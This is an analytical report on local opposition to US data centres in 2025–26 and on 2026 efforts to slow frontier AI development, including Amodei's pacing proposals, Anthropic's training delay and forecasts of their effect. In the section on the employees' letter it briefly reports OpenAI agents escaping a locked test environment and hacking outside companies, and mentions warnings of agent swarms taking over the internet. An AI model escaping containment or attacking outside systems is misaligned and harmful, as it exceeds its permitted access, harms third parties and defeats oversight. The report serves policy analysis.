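|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
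| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | – | at least $260 billion |

Data Center Watch's totals include delayed projects, which may still open, so they overstate what opponents have stopped for good. Its first report, which covered the period to March 2025, found $64 billion of affected projects. *The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) divides that sum into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If opponents blocked the same share over the whole of 2025, they would have blocked about $44 billion of that year's $156 billion. The share has probably risen since,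 because by Heatmap's count about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, so a few very large campuses that only one tracker counted could account for most of the gap. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they would cost.

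All three trackers show far more opposition than two years ago. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Relae's count of 16 cancellations is up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The growth has not been steady, though. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026.

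Opponents did not clearly cause every cancellation. Local governments formally refused seven of Relae's 16 projects, zoning bans ended another four, and developers withdrew the remaining five. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a developer in Wake County, North Carolina, dropped a 250-megawatt project after protests and petitions but blamed a change in zoning rules. A developer that could not find a tenant or enough electricity might prefer to blame local opponents, much as utilities had reason to blame regulators for cancelled reactors.

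### How the losses compare with spending

Heatmap's $260 billion is about a third of the $800 billion or more that it expects the largest technology companies to invest in 2026, but the two figures cover different periods. The $260 billion is the announced value of projects over their whole construction, often in several phases, while the $800 billion is one year of capital spending. If developers would have spent the $260 billion evenly over four years, the loss is $65 billion a year, or about 8% of the 2026 investment. The loss is smaller if developers would have dropped some of the projects anyway or have moved some of the money to other sites.

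Fortune puts blocked projects at 8% to 20% of a year's capital spending. The upper figure comes from dividing Data Center Watch's $156 billion of blocked and delayed projects in 2025 by the $785 billion that Moody's expected six companies to spend in 2026. It therefore has the same problem, and it also counts delayed projects as blocked.

Many announced data centres would never have opened, even without local opposition. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) cites a count by the energy research firm Currence, which found that developers have announced about 190 gigawatts of capacity since 2024. They planned to open about 16 gigawatts of it in 2026, and at that pace building all of it would take 12 years. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, or about 2.5% of the announced total, though this comparison is rough because Currence's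 count may include sites outside the United States. Developers can also propose the same data centre in several places to see which will accept it, so they lose little if one refuses.

When opponents stop a data centre, they usually do so early. Cancellations tend to come before a developer has made any physical investment, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The same was true of the American reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s. At that stage, a fairly small extra expense or delay can make a developer leave.

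### Shortages of power and chips

Shortages have probably delayed more capacity than opponents have. Currence expects 30% to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due in 2026 to open late, mainly because of limited electricity and slow construction. By July developers were building only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The research firm Sightline Climate had warned in February that up to half of the year's projects worldwide could be delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Both firms put the capacity with no sign of construction at 11 gigawatts, so they may be using the same data, and the second estimate adds little to the first.

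SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, disputes the claim that half of American data-centre capacity is late. It agrees that some sites have been delayed, including one for Oracle that it now expects in 2029, but found others on schedule. Moody's considers chip shortages a more pressing limit than local opposition. Data centres were on course to use nearly half of the world's supply of memory chips in 2026.

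The causes are hard to separate because people who fear higher bills also oppose supplying data centres from the public grid. Some causes are likely to last longer than others. A shortage of memory chips raises their price, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more, but a town that has banned data centres has no similar incentive to lift the ban unless someone offers it one.

### Saline Township

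Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people outside Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data centre that would cost about $16 billion. On 10 September the township's board voted four to one against the rezoning. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued.

The developer's lawyers accused Saline Township of exclusionary zoning, which means using land rules to shut out a legitimate use. American laws against exclusionary zoning began as a way to stop towns from keeping out poorer people and minorities. A Michigan township can also break these laws by creating a category for industrial land but assigning no land to it. Saline had done this, and the lawyers called the category "mere window dressing", as Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*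 reports.

Saline Township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win and warned that the landowners might add a claim for damages. They mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community, which the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called rare but not impossible. A judgment of that size would have cost the township about $22,000 per resident, so even a one-in-twenty chance of it meant an expected cost of $1,100 each. A township with one case cannot spread the cost of losing over many projects, as a large developer can.

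In October the board voted four to one to settle. The agreement limits the data centre to 250 acres and its noise to 55 decibels, and it bars the developer from expanding the site or using water for cooling. Related Digital promised $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects. The company also expected the township to receive at least $1.6 million a year and local schools $8 million a year.

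The one-off payments come to less than 0.1% of the project's cost. A resident told Planet Detroit that the money was "probably a joke" to the developer and that the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and pointed out that the township would have had none of these protections if it had lost in court.

By April 2026, Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone had secured financing and major construction was under way, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center*. Oracle will use the site, which will draw more than a gigawatt, about a quarter of the local utility's current peak demand. The settlement had ended the zoning case, but Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, was still appealing against the approval of the utility's contracts to supply the power. Nessel argued that the utility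 had redacted the contracts so heavily that nobody could check its promise to protect other customers from higher bills. The data centre needs that electricity to operate, just as the Shoreham nuclear plant needed an evacuation plan. But the regulator had already given conditional approval, and construction continued during the appeal.

Saline was unusually exposed because it had no industrial land. Lucas thought other communities might be better able to refuse, and the board of nearby Howell Township also voted against rezoning land for a data centre. Other developers have since begun to sue communities that turn them down, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A refusal is therefore most likely to hold up where the local government has planned for it, for instance by setting aside industrial land elsewhere.

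### Pauses in Maine, New York and Texas

By July 2026, American local governments had adopted more than 100 moratoriums (temporary legal bans on new permits or building) for data centres, according to the law firm Linklaters, and legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills on the subject.

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, in April 2026. It would have stopped new data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The state's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so legislators may have more success in 2027.

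New York's legislature passed a broad moratorium in June. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had previously wanted to leave the matter to local governments, issued a narrower executive order on 14 July. For up to a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for new data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more. Including "can consume" prevents developers from avoiding the limit by building a large site and promising to run it at low power. Projects that already hold their permits can go ahead. This exemption, known as grandfathering, limits the order's reach but spares the state from fighting the owners with the most sunk costs.

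New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres affected 39 pending applications in a state with four such centres, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. But by May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts to New York's grid, so the pause blocks much more future capacity than the current size of the state's market suggests. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch wants a pause of about three years. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, a concentrated interest of the kind Olson described, opposes any pause because its members would lose construction work.

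Texas has a much larger share of the industry. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre applying to connect to the grid, and stopped approvals until they finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 gigawatts is more than ten times the capacity of all the projects cancelled nationwide in 2025, but a delay is much less serious than a cancellation, and many of the connection requests were speculative.

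The Texas pause also left out many data centres, though about 300 large ones faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that environmental regulators were already reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November. A governor can impose or lift a pause within a day, without a vote in the legislature.

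### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and 40 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts votes in 13 states. The counts probably differ because there is no agreed definition of a data-centre measure. Some measures rejected a particular project, and others restricted data centres before anyone had proposed one. In Ohio, all ten cities and villages that voted on charter amendments supported by the campaign group Conserve Ohio passed them, several with more than 70% of the vote.

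The 40 wins make opposition look more unanimous than it is, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already organised. National polls are a better guide. A Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans, including more than 60% of Republicans, would oppose a data centre in their community. Fewer would oppose a nuclear or gas plant. Another poll, reported by TechRadar, put opposition at 59%. These polls measured opposition to a nearby data centre, so they do not show how many people want fewer data centres nationally.

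Several winning candidates for governor had promised or demanded a pause, including Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. Data centres do not explain all of these results, since voters had many other concerns. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

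The AI industry also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups linked to it spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and one of them, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio. Ruddock concludes that the spending achieved little. But most of the money went to contests between candidates, so the results are weak evidence about whether a well-funded campaign could win a local vote on a data centre.

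In November some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Developers could not avoid a national law by moving to another state. The law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and President Trump has described opposition to data centres as Chinese propaganda. Experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of Chinese interference.

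### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Fortune describes a refused permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign" for a hyperscaler with many possible sites. Spending figures support this view. The companies kept raising their capital spending forecasts for 2026 while Data Center Watch recorded 120 blocked or delayed projects in the first half of the year. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the cancellations and moratoriums but reported that construction starts were still rising sharply.

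The trackers cannot show whether local opposition reduces total investment in data centres or only moves it, because they count the projects opponents stop without subtracting those developers build elsewhere instead. If opponents stop a $4 billion project in one county and the developer builds it in the next, the total recorded as stopped still rises by $4 billion.

Moving to another site delays a project, and the length of the delay depends on how soon the new site can get electricity. If a company loses a site that could have had power in 2027 and its next-best site must wait until 2030, it loses three years of income from that data centre or has to pay for its own generators. Opponents therefore do the most damage where power is available soon, and very little where a project was already waiting for a connection. Currence finds that sites planning to generate some or all of their own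 power make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity, so the developers of the largest campuses are already preparing to depend less on the grid.

The argument that local opposition is becoming a national constraint is based on how fast it is spreading. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states three months later. Some local governments have also restricted data centres pre-emptively. When Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the nearby city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031 although nobody had proposed one. DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications. That decision may matter more than dozens of rural bans because Loudoun is at the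 centre of the country's largest data-centre market.

About $1 trillion of proposed investment now faces sustained or meaningful opposition, according to Heatmap. If half of it failed, as half of this year's contested projects did, developers would lose $500 billion of planned sites. At Saline's price of roughly $16 billion per gigawatt, that is about 31 gigawatts, or a sixth of the capacity on Currence's list. Companies would still have more proposals than they could build in the next few years, unless the failures included most of the sites with early access to power.

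So far the evidence favours the view that local opposition moves projects and raises their cost without reducing the total amount built. But it is too early for the evidence to show much else, because companies that began building in the autumn of 2026 generally obtained their sites and permits earlier, and a project refused that autumn might not have opened until 2028. If refusals are starting to limit construction nationally, construction starts should weaken during 2027 while companies still have money and chips to use. If demand for AI fell at the same time, it would be much harder to tell whether refusals had caused the decline.

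### What would satisfy the opponents

Most complaints are about the data centres themselves, including higher electricity bills, water use, noise, and tax breaks for wealthy companies. According to Miquel Vila, lead researcher at Data Center Watch, Republicans more often mention property values, secrecy and the changing character of their area, while Democrats more often mention the environment. Studies cited by Rogelberg project that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Support for data centres falls by half if they add $10 a month to people's bills, according to the Uptime Institute.

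A developer can afford to address many of these complaints. Suppose a $16 billion data centre adds $10 a month to the bills of 200,000 households. Repaying them all would cost $24 million a year, or 0.15% of the construction cost. The developer has another reason to pay if it has already ordered its chips. If $10 billion of chips stay useful for five years, each month they sit in a warehouse wastes about $170 million. The developer would then gain by offering a town several times what Saline received, if the offer saved even one month.

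Companies have started to make such offers. Google has bought a large set of planned renewable energy projects, and Amazon has invested more in solar power and batteries. States can also require concessions by law. Hochul's moratorium order gives New York a year to write rules that protect electricity customers, the grid and water supplies. Developers that meet the rules could presumably then build, but later and at higher cost.

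Not every opponent is open to such a bargain. Under Ohio's charter amendments, no official can accept a developer's offer, because only another vote can change the amendments. Some people also oppose AI itself, and Vila hears arguments against it from both the right and the left. They can work with neighbours who are worried about water or noise while both want the same building stopped. The alliance may end if the developer offers cheaper electricity and quieter fans, which would satisfy the neighbours without limiting what the owner does with the chips, including training a stronger model.

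## Attempts in 2026 to slow frontier AI development

In 2026 other people, including employees and chief executives of the companies training stronger models, tried to slow that training directly. By early December their clearest result was a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The employees' letter and the September call

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several alarming disclosures that preceded the calls for a slowdown. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own,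 had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easy for companies to support. In a statement endorsing the letter, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

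Amodei went further on 12 September. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed on social media (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). All four endorsements came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

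If the four men meant what they wrote, each would rather slow down than race as long as the others did too, and verification might be enough to hold them to a slower pace. But they gave up nothing by posting, and the posts didn't commit their companies to anything. A developer that planned to keep racing would also have had reason to agree, since refusing would have looked reckless.

### The law Amodei proposes

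On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a proposed federal law. He still rejects a pause. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely.

His law would have five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
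2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
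5. The government would control the pace of the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of ability before safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human understanding the process. Amodei says that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies have used AI in smaller parts of the work for years, so a ban on all AI assistance would prohibit much ordinary programming. A waiting period avoids having to decide which kinds of help are dangerous.

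Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he is otherwise critical of Anthropic's strategy.

### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and he promised to extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

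Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its work on stronger models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

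As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for the industry.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose a false claim this public. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they can see the company's schedule from before the pause.

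### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The group used a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, and assumed that Anthropic postponed the pretraining run but continued all its other research. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the delayed AI model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for six weeks would set research back by about two and a half days. When the run starts, it can also use any better methods the researchers have found in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the estimate.

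A waiting period delays progress more because it applies again to each new model. But it also delays progress by less than the total time waited, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations, they wait 360 days and lose 120.

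Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Their results are in the last column of the table, beside Lifland's.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
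|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

In the estimates for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company could weaken a real rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them a clear enough advance to trigger the wait.

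The results also depend on how much AI speeds up research. If each new model made researchers only 1.2 times as fast, a 60-day wait would set research back 10 days instead of 20. The AI Futures Project expects a large effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They had just seen an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

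In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". His present proposals would gain less than half a year on any of these estimates, unless the government used its power to lengthen the wait or block models. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel of forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a year or more.

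OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that scored better than a set level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but would be easy to get around. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that scored badly because it never used the letter Z. The limit would also not cover improvements made after pretraining. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

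### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after going public. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press. The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors.

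The share price shows little sign that investors minded the delay. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they rose about 8%, to $98.85. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Other news may have moved them, and investors who expected the technology to be delayed by only a few days had little reason to sell. Their reaction is therefore not evidence of how they would respond to a year-long pause.

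Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A shareholder who sued over profits lost to a safety delay would therefore have a weak case. But the law also leaves the directors free to move quickly, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting the public purpose.

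Nine days before the listing, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. Investors could read the statement as a warning or as a reason to buy.

Anthropic has also committed to buy $30 billion of cloud capacity from Microsoft, which announced the commitment in November 2025. Delaying a training run does not reduce that obligation, although Anthropic can use the capacity to serve customers in the meantime. Anthropic also faces pressure from rivals. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

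Some opponents of a pause fear that investors would not come back afterwards. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress, because AI progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. The collapse of fibre investment in 2001 makes this plausible, at least for companies without profits from other businesses.

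### Congress, the courts and the White House

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further than Amodei, proposing a ban rather than a slowdown. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, argues that it would criminalise AI that people use today. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

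Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But President Trump could veto a ban or a national moratorium on data centres. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, would lobby the federal government for a pause only after an incident about ten times as severe as the escape of OpenAI's agents. Until then, he recommends focusing on the companies and on California, where a state law or an executive order could impose a pause.

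A group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to halt further development of the most advanced models, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The case is only weeks old. A judge may accept that these warnings were sincere and still doubt that a law about business practices allows a court to stop a whole field of research.

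The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not require anyone to slow down, even if the auditors find reasons to.

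After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither government has accepted a limit on AI training or offered the inspections needed to check one.

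### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Some people were already suspicious of Anthropic's motives before the plan. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause came just days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

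The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would cost a company worth over a trillion dollars very little but could burden a new developer. The waiting period would instead hold back the leader most and give followers time to catch up, because it applies to a model much stronger than those before it. Amodei's support for stricter state laws and full liability also makes little sense as a way to protect Anthropic. None of this proves his motives are pure, but Congress could keep the waiting period and exempt small developers from the rest.

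### The fear of losing to China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American developer adopted a 60- to 90-day wait, and this delayed the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months, the delay would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. A much longer American slowdown would eliminate the lead unless China also slowed down.

Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can hold China back in other ways, chiefly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Better security for model weights also helps, because a lead matters little if a rival can steal the model. Lifland thinks Amodei underestimates the problem because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He argues that the United States should pause at once to show China that it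 is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Whether the United States needs an agreement with China depends on how long the safety work will take. It can delay for a few months on its own, but a decade's delay would require an agreement, and the current talks are far from reaching one.

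### Whether one company's pause matters

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, thinks Amodei's promise amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous levels of ability. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

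Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good reply to the accusation that Anthropic has given up nothing, since a company two months ahead would lose most of its lead. It does not answer Häggström's question, which is how much later the danger will arrive. A delay that sets one company back a lot can still postpone the danger very little, because its rivals carry on.

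A company could limit its losses from a larger pause by attaching conditions to it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one developer stop training stronger models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if the others do not follow. In the race game, this resembles pacing for one round to see whether the rival does too. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

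Anthropic's delay comes with no such condition, but it lets the company practise waiting, which Lifland considers an advantage. It also gives employees at other developers an example to point to. Amodei relies on this effect, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. By early December, none of the other three companies whose leaders had agreed with him in September had announced a matching delay.

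### What each route would do to committed money

| Route | Payments already owed for chips, leases and energy | Orders not yet placed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| White House accord, US–China talks so far | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all developers | Unchanged | Probably little change |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Unchanged, but more chips would serve customers | Lower if customers did not need the spare chips |
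| Long halt to frontier training, by law or court order | Still owed, but some developers might be unable to pay | Much lower |

A developer would generally still owe rent on its data centres even under a ban on training, because renting them would remain legal. Alphabet or Meta could pay the rent from other income, but OpenAI could not for long. If OpenAI failed, suppliers such as Oracle would bear part of the loss.

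The Sanders and Casar bill could also reduce the value of existing investment if its list of "precursor" traits covered models now in use. Owners would lose income from chips already running, and businesses that rely on those models would oppose the bill. A ban limited to training stronger models would leave that income intact and be easier to pass, while still slowing the part of AI development that worried the letter's signatories.

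## What separates the reversals from the failures to reverse

The cases range from Anthropic's postponement of one training run by at least six weeks to Austria's permanent abandonment of a finished power station. The table lists Austria and Germany separately, and also the American supersonic airliner and Concorde, because the outcomes differed within each pair. Amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

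| Case | Money spent at the turning point | Who decided | Trigger | Did rivals go on? | Who bore the loss | Kind of reversal | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors, 1974–82 | About $10 billion on 100 cancelled reactors | Utilities | Slower demand growth, costly borrowing | Yes, France and later China | Investors, customers, taxpayers | Halt to new building | Mostly |
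| Austria, 1978 | 5.2 billion schillings, plant finished | Voters | A party contest that followed local protests | Yes | Taxpayers, customers | Closure before opening, halt to new building | Yes |
| Germany, 2002–23 | Plants built long before | Parliament | Greens in government, then Fukushima | Yes, France | Owners, taxpayers, people harmed by coal smoke | Closure of existing capacity | Yes, after a brief extension |
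| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | $864 million | Congress | Yearly funding vote after a campaign on noise and cost | Yes | Taxpayers, Boeing's workers | Halt to new building | Yes |
| Concorde, 1964–74 | About £40 million by 1966, most of the development cost by 1974 | Two governments | Airlines lost interest | The Soviet Union did | Taxpayers | Slower growth only (16 aircraft, not 60) | Yes |
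| Fibre, 2000–02 | Industry debts above $1 trillion | Investors and lenders | Too little demand for the capacity | No, most stopped together | Shareholders, lenders, suppliers | Slower growth | About four years |
| Safeguard missile defence, 1976 | Nearly $6 billion | Congress | Treaty limits, doubts about performance | Only within the treaty's limits | Taxpayers, nearby towns | Closure, halt to new building | Until 2002 |
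| Data centres, 2025–26 | Usually little | Local governments, governors, developers | Bills, water, noise | Yes, at other sites | Developers | Halt to new building at some sites | Too early to tell |
| Frontier training, 2026 | $1.1 trillion on AI by four hyperscalers | Anthropic | Safety and security concerns | Yes | Anthropic, so far little | Halt to training one stronger model | Due to end in January 2027 |

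The amount already spent explains little. Congress closed Safeguard after spending nearly $6 billion, while Britain stayed in Concorde after spending about £40 million.

### Six explanations

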